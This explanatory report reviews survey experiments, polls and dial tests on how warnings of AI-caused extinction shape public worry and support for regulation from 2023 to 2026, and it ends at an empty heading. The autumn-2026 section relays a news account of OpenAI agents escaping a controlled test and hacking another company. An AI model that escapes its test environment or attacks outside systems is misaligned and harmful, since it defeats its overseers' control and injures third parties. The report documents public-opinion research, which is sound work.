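# How warnings of AI extinction affect public concern and support for regulation: the experimental evidence

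## How are warnings about AI extinction tested on the public?

Since 2023, university researchers, campaign groups and polling firms have studied how the public responds to warnings that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. Most of these studies give a sample of people a message, then ask how worried they are, what they think about regulation and how ready they are to act. Extinction framing, which many of the papers call "existential-risk framing", presents AI mainly as a threat to humanity's survival. Researchers usually compare it with a message about present harms, meaning damage that AI does or could do now, such as biased decisions, misinformation, lost jobs or harm to children.

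Warnings that AI could cause human extinction reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should have the same global priority as pandemics and nuclear war. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. The organisers wrote in the preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the gravest risks, and that they wanted to open up discussion (reproduced in DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023).

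For anyone who wanted AI regulated, the statement raised the question of whether such warnings help or might backfire. People could disbelieve them. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), published the same day, suggested in its headline that the warning might be a marketing ploy. People could also believe the warnings and despair, or lose interest in present harms, a possibility that researchers call the distraction hypothesis. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement, but a poll like this can't show what a warning does, because it only measures opinion at one moment. The effect of a warning is the difference between people's answers with it and their answers without it. Researchers have four main ways of measuring that difference, or something close to it.

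### Four designs

In a randomised survey experiment, chance decides who sees which message. Suppose a researcher recruits 1,000 people and flips a coin for each. If it lands heads, the person reads an article about AI and extinction; if it lands tails, they read one about gardening. Everyone then rates the danger of AI from 1 to 10. The extinction readers average 5.6 and the gardening readers 5.2. Because the coin flips made the groups alike in age, politics and temperament, apart from chance differences, the researcher can attribute the gap of 0.4 to the article. The gardening readers are the control group, which in other studies sees no message. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used this design three times, with 10,800 participants in all. They showed people five headlines about extinction, five about present harms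 or five about AI's benefits, while the control group saw none.

Random assignment supports the claim that a warning changed people's answers, but it does not show whether the warning would have the same effect outside a survey or how long the effect would last. Participants know they are in a survey, and they read text that someone scrolling might skip. They also usually answer within minutes, and the effect may fade within days.

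A before-and-after test asks the same people the same question twice, with the message in between. If visitors to a library talk rate the danger at 4 on average when they arrive and 6 when they leave, the talk may have changed their minds. But some visitors may simply have thought harder the second time, or the doubters may have left early without filling in the second form. Without a control group, the organiser cannot tell. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* used a before-and-after test in ten surveys of American and Dutch adults. In each survey, fifty people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, saw a media item and estimated again, and the study counted any rise in a participant's percentage as an effect. People asked twice for a number they have never considered will often give two different answers, so some estimates would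 rise even without the media item.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk before and after the event. Of roughly 180 people in the room, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, and the researchers could match both sets of answers for 89 people. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its median estimate of the risk was already about 50% before the talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this self-selection, and also that people who have just heard a speaker argue that something is dangerous may feel social pressure to rate the danger higher.

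That pressure is close to what methodologists call a demand effect, in which respondents change their answers to match what they guess the researcher wants. This is the standard objection to survey research on persuasion, but it is weaker than it sounds for randomised online surveys. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a randomly chosen group what the researchers hoped to find. On average, this did not change the results. Even paying participants to give the expected answer did not shift the results consistently. This may be partly because each participant sees only one version of the message and has to guess what the others look like. de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the later evidence and also judge that the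 effects are likely to be limited in well-designed studies. These findings do not extend to a lecture audience, which has had an hour to pick up cues from the speaker. Mummolo and Peterson studied questionnaires that people fill in by themselves, and they contrast these with laboratory settings, where participants pick up cues from the researcher in person.

Researchers can also combine the two designs by asking everyone twice and giving the message only to a random half. Some worry that asking the question before the message primes people or makes them cling to their first answer. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, a working paper, cites a 2021 study in which Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found that asking beforehand made estimates more precise without biasing them. If they are right, the weak point of the Harvard test is its lack of a control group, not the repeated question.

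Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, asks people to compare messages with one another. A respondent might see four sentences, one each about lost jobs, chatbots and children, online fraud, and extinction, and pick the most and least compelling. This repeats with new sets of four until the researcher can rank the whole list. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) used this method to test 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four, so each message appeared about three times. The researchers prefer MaxDiff to ordinary ratings because people who rate messages one at a time tend to rate many of them highly, whereas a forced choice reveals differences.

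Respondents have to pick a best and a worst message even if all four sentences in the invented example would persuade people to sign a petition, or none would. MaxDiff therefore ranks the messages on the list but does not estimate how any of them affects a person's opinions. The ranking also depends on the drafting, since with three messages to a theme, one clumsy sentence can lower the theme's position.

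In a dial test, a small group listens to a script while each member turns a dial to show approval or disapproval second by second. For example, twenty voters might watch a two-minute video with their dials starting at 50 out of 100. If the average rises to 70 when the narrator mentions children and falls to 40 at the word "extinction", the campaign might cut the line containing that word. The dial is good at identifying the sentence an audience dislikes, but it doesn't show whether the whole message persuaded them. Mitchell (2015), in *Public Opinion, Thinly Sliced and Served Hot*, describes how the media researcher John Baggaley stopped a television producer from sacking a presenter whose appearances drew low ratings. Baggaley pointed out that the man might still be a good teacher. Mitchell adds that dial groups usually have fewer than 100 people, often chosen by rough criteria such as "undecided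 Ohio voters", and that the same advertisement scores better early in a session than late.

Order matters especially for extinction messages, because scriptwriters tend to put them late in the script. The consultancy Engagious ran dial tests on AI risk with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. The narrative it recommends in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) begins with current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, before moving to catastrophe. Engagious also rewrote several passages between its two rounds, so researchers cannot attribute any better response to the second script to a single passage as confidently as they could with random assignment.

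Some organisations use more than one method. The research for the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) covered 8,255 people and included both group discussions and survey experiments. Researchers can use group discussions to learn why a phrase bothers people, then run an experiment to test whether that matters.

### Five outcomes

A message may work on one outcome and not on another. One outcome is risk perception, which is how likely or how serious a person thinks a danger is. Survey answers about it can be ambiguous. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, point out that a respondent who reports being "concerned" about AI ending the human race may mean that the event is probable, that it would be terrible, or that the thought keeps them anxious. Hoes and Gilardi similarly came to suspect that their first measure, of what AI is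 capable of causing, mixed likelihood with impact, and in their later studies they asked about each separately.

Perceived efficacy is the belief that something can be done, both that a remedy would work (a law would make AI safer) and that the person or group could help bring it about (people like me could help get the law passed). Support for a policy is approval of a measure such as a licensing agency or a pause in development, and it requires nothing further of the respondent. Willingness to act is a stated readiness to sign, write, donate, protest or talk about the issue. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial of March 2026 in which Social Change Lab used willingness to act as its main measure with 3,467 British adults. But many people who say they would write to their representative never do.

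Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems that people consider important. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that it matters a great deal in politics, because elites and institutions settle policy on low-salience issues with little regard to public opinion. Salience is also hard to measure in an experiment about AI, because answering a series of questions about AI already draws respondents' attention to it.

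Suppose that 500 people read a sober article on AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe this century rises from 5% to 15%, while a control group's stays at 5%. A week later, a pollster asks the readers to name the most important problems facing the country. They name rent, hospitals and crime, as they would have done without the article, because a 15% chance of something in the distant future is less pressing than next month's rent. The article has raised their perception of the risk but not the salience of AI as an issue, so a legislator who reads the poll has no new reason to act.

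Real surveys contain similar gaps. In an April 2023 poll that Elsey and Moss analysed, an estimated 70% of American adults wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, but 72% worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. Asking only one of those questions would have given a misleading picture of the public.

### How to read an effect

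Experimenters usually report an effect as a coefficient. In Hoes and Gilardi's third study, 4,800 Americans rated how capable AI is of causing existential harm on a scale from 1 to 10. Those who had seen the extinction headlines scored 0.31 points higher on average than the control group, so the coefficient is 0.31. That is about 3% of the scale's range. The same average could result from everyone moving by about a third of a point, or from one person in ten moving by three points while the rest didn't change.

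Chance alone will produce some gap between any two groups. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the message had no effect. Here it was 0.04, just under the customary threshold of 0.05. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95 in 100 intervals would contain the true effect. A coefficient of 0.31 with a p-value of 0.04 implies an interval from barely above zero to about 0.6, so the data fit a negligible effect nearly as well as one twice the estimate.

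Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across their three studies, meaning that they recorded them before collecting the data. If none of the 69 effects existed, a threshold of 0.05 would still produce three or four "significant" results on average. Statisticians therefore adjust p-values upward when a study contains many tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, and other methods are less strict. After Hoes and Gilardi's adjustment, the p-value of 0.04 rose to 0.25, which is no longer persuasive evidence of an effect.

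The same study also measured capability on a scale from 1 to 5, and on that measure the headlines had a statistically significant effect (coefficient 0.25, adjusted p = 0.01). The result on the closely related measure was not significant, but that isn't evidence that the headlines had no effect. A reader who knew only one of the two results would be too confident that the headlines had an effect, or too confident that they didn't.

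At the Harvard talk, 29 people raised their estimate of the risk and 6 lowered it. Kestin and Soares calculate that this split is 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move upward than if moves up and down were equally likely. That is strong evidence that the answers shifted, but it doesn't show whether the argument, the occasion or politeness caused the shift.

### Who runs the studies

Hoes and Gilardi are political scientists at the University of Zurich. Elsey and Moss work at Rethink Priorities, a non-partisan think tank. Many of the other studies come from organisations with a stake in the results. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* has a lead author from the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. The paper's stated purpose is to mobilise the public. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence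 Research Institute, co-wrote the book discussed at Harvard and was the speaker that evening.

A sponsor's aims can influence a study through the choice of messages, the wording of questions and the decision about which results to publish. Wording alone may shift results by several percentage points. YouGov had found 58–61% support for a pause in AI research, but Elsey and Moss found 51% after changing the wording to reduce demand effects. They wrote that "some" technology leaders had called for the pause, where one YouGov version had mentioned more than a thousand, and added a line about leaders who disagreed. The samples also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by a policy group called the AI Policy Institute, includes a notice that the size of the majority for oversight depends on the question.

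The direction of a sponsor's bias is not always obvious. Seismic and Soares both want the public to take AI risk seriously, but they have opposite stakes in extinction framing. Trippenbach and colleagues argue at length that talk of extinction fails, then report a test in which it came last. Soares has built a public campaign on the premise that it can succeed. These stakes don't make either result wrong, but they are a reason to look closely at who wrote the messages and what respondents saw in each case.

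Outsiders can check a study's results only if the researchers give them access to the evidence. Hoes and Gilardi deposited their data and code in a public archive, along with the plans they had registered in advance. Engagious, a consultancy, offers to "test, refine, and validate" a client's message. Its summary of the 2026 dial tests doesn't name a client or give the number of participants or the scores. The firm's account of what moved participants may well be accurate, but readers can't check it.

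## What did the public already think, and how has that changed since 2023?

When researchers began testing extinction warnings in 2023, most Americans already wanted AI regulated, although few worried much about it. By the autumn of 2026, more people had the danger in mind, and most told pollsters that it concerned them. Support for regulation has stayed high. An experiment can only measure what a message adds to existing opinions, so its results depend partly on when it took place and which opinion the message was meant to change.

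### Opinion in the spring of 2023

Rethink Priorities ran two polls that spring, each with about 2,400 American adults. In the first, the April poll by Elsey and Moss, 70% wanted an agency like the Food and Drug Administration to regulate AI and 21% were opposed, while 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it. Most respondents (72%) worried little or not at all. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for within 50 years. When respondents had to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. On balance, 48% expected AI to do good and 31% expected it to do harm.

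The second poll took place on 2 and 3 June, days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Rethink Priorities found that 59% of respondents agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that about a quarter of the objectors it studied rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100. The most common answer was about 1% and the median was 15%. A minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 26%, so the mean is a poor guide to what a typical respondent believed.

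Both polls recruited people through Prolific, an online panel that pays its members to take part in studies. The researchers adjusted the results to match the adult population on characteristics such as age, education and party. This corrects for too many graduates in the sample, for example, but not for other ways in which people who join survey panels may differ from those who don't.

Some people may not have held these views firmly. Elsey and Moss warned that some answers on such an unfamiliar subject might be "pseudo-opinions", formed on the spot because a pollster asked. The June report adds that people who agreed with the statement might not support specific policies to put it into effect.

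### How far the question shapes the answer

Support for a pause in AI development varied by 20 percentage points between polls in 2023. YouGov (2023) got the highest figure on 3 April, when it told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". The lowest figure comes from a poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours caution, and is reported in a survey review by the research group AI Impacts. YouGov repeated its question later in April in three versions, including one that gave no context and one that added an opposing view. The table also includes a Politico poll of September 2026, which Common Dreams reported.

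| Poll | Question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | Six-month pause, with the leaders' letter | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov repeat, April 2023 | Six-month pause: no context / letter / letter and opposing view | 58% / 61% / 60% | 19–23% |
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | Pause, with "some" leaders for it and others against | 51% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | "Legally enforced" pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |
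| Politico, September 2026 | Pause on more advanced models, or continued development | 48% | 31% |

The YouGov repeat is the best guide to the effect of wording, because the same poll used all three versions. Mentioning the letter raised support by only three points. The same wording had drawn eight points more support in the first poll, so something else, perhaps the sample or the very short survey format, mattered more than the letter. Elsey and Moss also offered a neutral option, which 20% chose, and this may have lowered support as much as their more balanced wording did.

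Answers to other questions varied more between polls. In January 2023 Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while Elsey and Moss found 48% three months later. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have brought hostile machines to mind, and its answer options gave less scope for mild optimism. But results also differed when the wording was nearly the same. Monmouth found 55% in favour of an agency like the Food and Drug Administration to regulate AI, 15 points lower than Elsey and Moss did.

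Answers to questions about extinction depend heavily on the time span and the answer scale. In an April 2023 YouGov poll that set no time limit, 44% called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely, twice the share who told Elsey and Moss that it was at least moderately likely within 50 years. On the verbal scale in Elsey and Moss's April poll, about two-thirds of people chose "not at all likely", but in June, when people had to give a percentage for the period up to 2100, only 13% answered zero.

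Pollsters also get different answers depending on whether they mention AI. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next century. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. A year earlier, YouGov had asked Britons to pick up to three items from a list, and 17% picked AI. Nearly everyone in the open survey wrote three answers, while people given the list seem to have chosen about two. Fewer choices per person should have made the list's percentages lower, but its figure for AI was almost double.

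Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or they may think of it but worry that it sounds silly. The American poll of April 2023 offers weak support for the second. On average, respondents guessed that 18% of the public thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, but only 9% said so themselves. The gap could mean that some respondents hid their own views, or that they overestimated other people's fears.

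### Who thinks of AI without a prompt?

The longest series on unprompted awareness comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that wants the public to know about existential risks. It asks people to list, in order of probability, three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. Anyone who names AI, robots or computers counts as aware, while "technology" is too vague to count. The samples consist of 300 American adults who are fluent in English, recruited through Prolific.

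The share of the US public aware of existential risk from AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* adds a fifth survey wave, taken after the start of what the group calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026, in which the share was 34%. The group cautions that the method is rough, that some participants contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously, and that the 34% means little by itself.

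The trend is more informative than any single figure. With 300 people in each wave, chance alone could explain the rise from 12% to 15%, but not the rise from 7% to 34%. The organisation also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is now growing faster. Awareness grew by about 5 points a year between April 2024 and December 2025, and the latest increase was 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 17. This is consistent with faster growth but doesn't establish it.

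"Awareness" is also an imprecise name for what the question measures. When the Existential Risk Observatory published its fourth wave, a reader pointed out that someone could know about the warnings and still think three other disasters more likely. The author agreed but doubted that this mattered much, arguing that few other causes of extinction compete for people's attention. The British survey gives some reason to doubt this, since respondents named climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics far more often than AI, and 25% named cosmic events such as asteroids. A person could therefore move into the "aware" group by becoming less afraid of a pandemic.

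### Worry before 2026

Rethink Priorities asked Americans its question about daily worry again in 2024 and 2025, as part of a survey called Pulse. The second wave, from February to April 2025, included about 5,600 people. In that wave, 56% worried only a little or not at all, down from 72% in April 2023. If one adult were picked at random from each of those two surveys, the one from 2025 would be more worried 59% of the time, counting ties as half. A figure of 50% would mean no change.

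Nearly all of that increase had happened by the first Pulse wave, in the summer of 2024. Comparing the two Pulse waves gives a figure of 51%. Rethink Priorities thought worry might be levelling off as people got used to AI, but also expected a major event to increase it.

In the same survey, respondents on average agreed that AI poses significant danger (1.2 on a scale from −3 to +3) and that bias and privacy are serious concerns (1.4). They were slightly against speeding up AI development (−0.3). Respondents who agreed with one statement about risk tended to agree with the others.

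*Study Report*, a smaller study by Travis M. for the organisation Clearer Thinking, gives more detail on what people feared. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI. Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control, and job losses. Extinction was not on the list. The nearest item, superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at almost everything), ranked below all four but averaged more than "somewhat concerned". Only the possible suffering of AI systems averaged below that level.

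The study also helps explain how people can favour regulation without worrying much from day to day. 55% expressed high concern about AI's effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on their own lives.

### The autumn of 2026

By September 2026 the warnings were widely reported. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report on an Ipsos poll, describes how OpenAI's agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, and how a researcher at Anthropic had resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. The poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, found that 69% had followed the news that leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

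Questions about extinction still produced very different figures. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. But in an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, only 33% rated human extinction a "high risk". According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% gave that rating to AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% to widespread job losses. These results are consistent if about a third of Americans think extinction is a high risk and another third think it possible enough to be concerning.

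In the nearest comparison from 2023, YouGov's first poll found 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. Some of the rise from that 46% to Quinnipiac's 73% is probably real, because unprompted awareness has also grown. How much is uncertain, because Quinnipiac's wording, that AI could "potentially threaten" survival, is easier to agree with than the claim that AI will end the human race.

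Large majorities wanted AI companies to slow down, but fewer wanted them to stop:

- In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called a slowdown a good thing and 13% a bad thing.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
- Quinnipiac offered the option of stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 30% chose it, while 47% preferred to slow down.
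- An AP-NORC poll, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that 64% thought development too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports from the same AP-NORC poll that about eight in ten also wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Politico's 48% support for a pause is no higher than the 2023 figures, but the questions differ too much to show that support has not changed.

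Support for oversight was higher still. Quinnipiac found that 91% thought it important to establish guardrails for AI, and that 86% would make companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 21 October, found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, while 12% wanted less. Navigator also notes that people still rank AI below issues such as inflation.

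Some measures changed little that year. Quinnipiac found that 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the share who saw AI as having a negative impact on society rose from 36% to 39% between August and September, a difference small enough to be chance.

Democrats now appear more worried about AI than Republicans. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In April 2023, Elsey and Moss found no party difference in support for a pause, and slightly more Republicans (6%) than Democrats (3%) named AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Travis M. still found no link between political views and overall concern in October 2025, but his sample was small, and the much larger Pulse survey had already found Democrats more worried that spring. The gap is narrower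 on policy. Navigator found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported more regulation.

Most of these polls are American, and the patterns may not hold elsewhere. In early November the research company Russian Field asked 1,800 Russians whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* ("Most Russians call the threat of losing control of AI real") reports that 59% said yes and 31% thought the fears exaggerated. Russians over 60 were the most likely to call the fears justified, whereas in the AP-NORC poll Americans under 30 expressed more concern than those over 60.

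### What this does to the experiments

The first consequence is that experiments can measure a smaller effect. The researcher shows the control group no warning, but by late 2026 most of its members had seen one elsewhere. Suppose that a first warning raises a person's rating of the danger from 5 to 6 and that later warnings add nothing. If nobody in the control group has seen a warning before, the measured effect is 1 point. If 70% of both groups have, the control group already averages 5.7 and the measured effect is 0.3, even though a first warning still raises a person's rating by 1 point.

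Familiarity could instead make a warning more convincing, if the news seems to bear it out. Either way, an effect measured in 2023 may not be the same today. Results may differ even between experiments from the same year. In 2026, Social Change Lab ran its British trial before the summer's incidents, while Engagious held its dial tests as news of them was breaking.

The second consequence is that high existing support limits how much a message can raise it. If 86% of people already support a measure, as in Quinnipiac's question on safety standards, no message can add more than 14 points. Most of the remaining people are opponents, who are presumably harder to persuade than the undecided. A message that persuaded half of the undecided and one in nine opponents would raise support by 3.5 points on Quinnipiac's figures, but by about 15 points on Elsey and Moss's figures on a pause, where far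 more people were undecided. A researcher would need about 1,400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the smaller effect, but only about 170 for the larger one. A study that finds no effect on support for regulation may therefore have tested a persuasive message on people who mostly supported regulation already.

Agreement that AI needs careful management had little room to rise even in 2023, when the research centre GovAI found that roughly nine in ten people in the United States and Europe already held that view. Researchers can detect more change by asking how strongly people agree, not only whether they do. Overall agreement among Europeans had risen by only about four points since 2017, but the share who "totally" agreed had gone from 53% to 68%.

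The ceiling is much less of a problem for other outcomes. In 2023 nearly three-quarters of Americans worried little about AI, and more than three-quarters thought extinction less than moderately likely within 50 years, so a warning had plenty of room to raise both worry and the perceived risk of extinction. Support for a pause also had room to grow, and warnings might affect it more than they affect support for regulation. In the April 2023 data, Rethink Priorities found that people who thought extinction more likely were more inclined to support a pause, while the link with support for regulation was too weak to be reliable. This correlation doesn't show that changing someone's mind about extinction would change their view of a pause.

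## Do extinction warnings make people more worried about AI?

In most of the direct tests, people rated AI as more dangerous after a warning than before it. The size of the increase is much less certain. Average estimates of the chance of catastrophe rose by nearly 7 percentage points in one test but only slightly more than 1 in another, and most of the tests had no control group.

### Videos and news articles

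Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory ran the earliest test in December 2022, with ten groups of 50 American or Dutch adults. Each group saw one media item, either a video or an article. The three videos featured Elon Musk, the YouTuber PewDiePie and the physicist Stephen Hawking, and three of the seven articles came from Dutch newspapers (Otto 2023, *Paper Summary*).

The participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Georgiadis also asked them, before and after, to name the three events most likely to cause extinction. On average, 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it higher, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. This second measure partly tests memory, since someone who has just watched a video about AI wiping out humanity will easily think of AI when asked again. Even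 so, of the roughly 93% of participants who left AI off their first list, more than half also left it off their second.

Videos raised awareness by an average of 4.8 points more than articles did, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain (p < 0.01). The video format itself may explain little of the gap, though. Georgiadis tested only three videos, and all the Dutch items were articles, so the comparison also mixes countries and languages. Readers of Otto's summary disagreed about why the Hawking video, a CNN report, did especially well, and a single video can't show who is right. Geoffrey Miller credited Hawking's reputation as a genius. Jakub Kraus replied that the CNBC article was also mostly about Hawking and had unremarkable effects, while most of the CNN video was an interview with James Barrat, a smooth-talking documentary-maker.

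Another reader, Peter Wildeford, warned against generalising from Prolific, the panel that supplied the participants, because its members are unusually liberal and well educated. In the study, participants with a bachelor's degree shifted more than others, by 3.0 points on average, so a sample with too many graduates probably overstates the effect on the whole population.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test with seven news items, each shown to 50 Americans, and added a question asking them to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

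| Item | Added AI to the list or moved it up | Rise in average estimate (points) | Rise in concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, *How to stop AI going rogue* | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Time, Eliezer Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Time, Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | 30–48% | about 4 | 1.3 |
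| Fox News, article on AI wiping out humanity | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News, video on the White House's response | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |

The Observatory attributes the differences to trust in the outlets. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC or Time when they saw an item from it, against 55% and 62% for the two Fox items. That fits the concern scores, but the two articles in Time raised the average estimate by 11 points and 4 points even though they came from the same outlet. Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for two decades, was calling for a complete shutdown, so the argument or its tone may have mattered more than the outlet. Judging by its title, the Fox video was about the government's reaction to the worries and may have given viewers few of the arguments behind them. The panel also leaned liberal, which makes it a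 poor test of how much Fox could persuade its own audience.

Chance could account for much of the rest. In groups of 50, the gap between 52% and 48% is two people, and each percentage has a margin of error of about 14 points. The average estimates in the CNN and Fox video groups rose by 8 or 9 points, but their medians were among those that moved least, which suggests that a few viewers raised the averages by giving much higher figures the second time.

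Among the same participants, support for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 rose from 24% before they saw an item to 39% afterwards, according to the Existential Risk Observatory. But support fell slightly in the Fox News groups. Several of the items argued directly for a pause, so the increase may be due to those arguments rather than to fear of extinction.

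### Short arguments

Written arguments moved people much less in a 2024 test. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of polling with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave a second estimate.

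The arguments were short and abstract. One of them, as it appears in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, goes roughly as follows:

1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own.
2. Nobody will work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare.
3. The systems will be competent enough to gain the power they need.
4. AI will therefore control most of the future, and people will fare badly.

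In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If all 500 participants answered both times, about 100 raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7 times in 100, so this is weak evidence that the arguments had any effect.

One of the eleven arguments was a sham. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. Two of the genuine arguments did worse than the sham at raising people's estimates, and people found only two more compelling. Some readers may have meant that the sham was a compelling argument about music, and with only about 45 readers per argument, the exact ranking is unreliable. Still, the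 results offer little evidence that the public can easily tell an argument for extinction risk from an irrelevant one.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, which surprised AI Impacts because campaigners use it so often. The text gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates of the chance of extinction, while participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. A reader suggested that the argument did badly because many participants learned from it that experts were less worried than they were.

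People's answers also depended on how they entered them. Participants who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice without remembering it. Those who chose between buttons for probability ranges gave lower estimates before reading anything. Nathan Young, who helped run the survey, thought the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. A difference of a few percentage points between two studies may therefore come from the answer format.

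The most striking result came from the first round, in which AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. A split this lopsided would occur by chance only about once in 80 times. Many of those who lowered their estimate still said they found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. Participants were not randomly assigned to rounds, so the rounds may have differed in other ways, but the counterarguments seem the most likely explanation. AI Impacts called the exercise a "small and scrappy poll", and all of its results should be treated with caution.

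### Asking people whether they changed

The success rate can be much higher when people judge for themselves whether their views changed. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* gave each of 100 Americans one of four texts about the dangers of AI, which took about three minutes to read and respond to. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation.

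Wilson did not ask participants how concerned they were beforehand, so these figures show how people thought their views had changed. The answer scale also offered three degrees of "more concerned" but only one option for "less concerned", which may have led participants to think they were expected to become more concerned. Twenty of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and family. In the AI Impacts poll, which compared people's earlier and later estimates, only 20% of estimates rose. The two studies used different texts and questions, but the wide gap between their results is a reason to distrust what people say about whether they were persuaded.

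Wilson concluded that the texts had a moderate effect on concern, citing a Cohen's f of 0.228. That statistic measures how much average concern scores differed between the four texts. It can't show how much the texts changed readers' concern, because nobody measured their concern beforehand. The differences between the texts could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

The highest-scoring text was a story in which people gradually hand control to AI systems until they can no longer take it back. Its readers averaged 1.88 on a scale from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned), compared with 1.24 for readers of a more technical explanation of how AI systems pursue goals too literally. The story also held people's attention longest, for a little over four minutes.

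### An evening at Harvard

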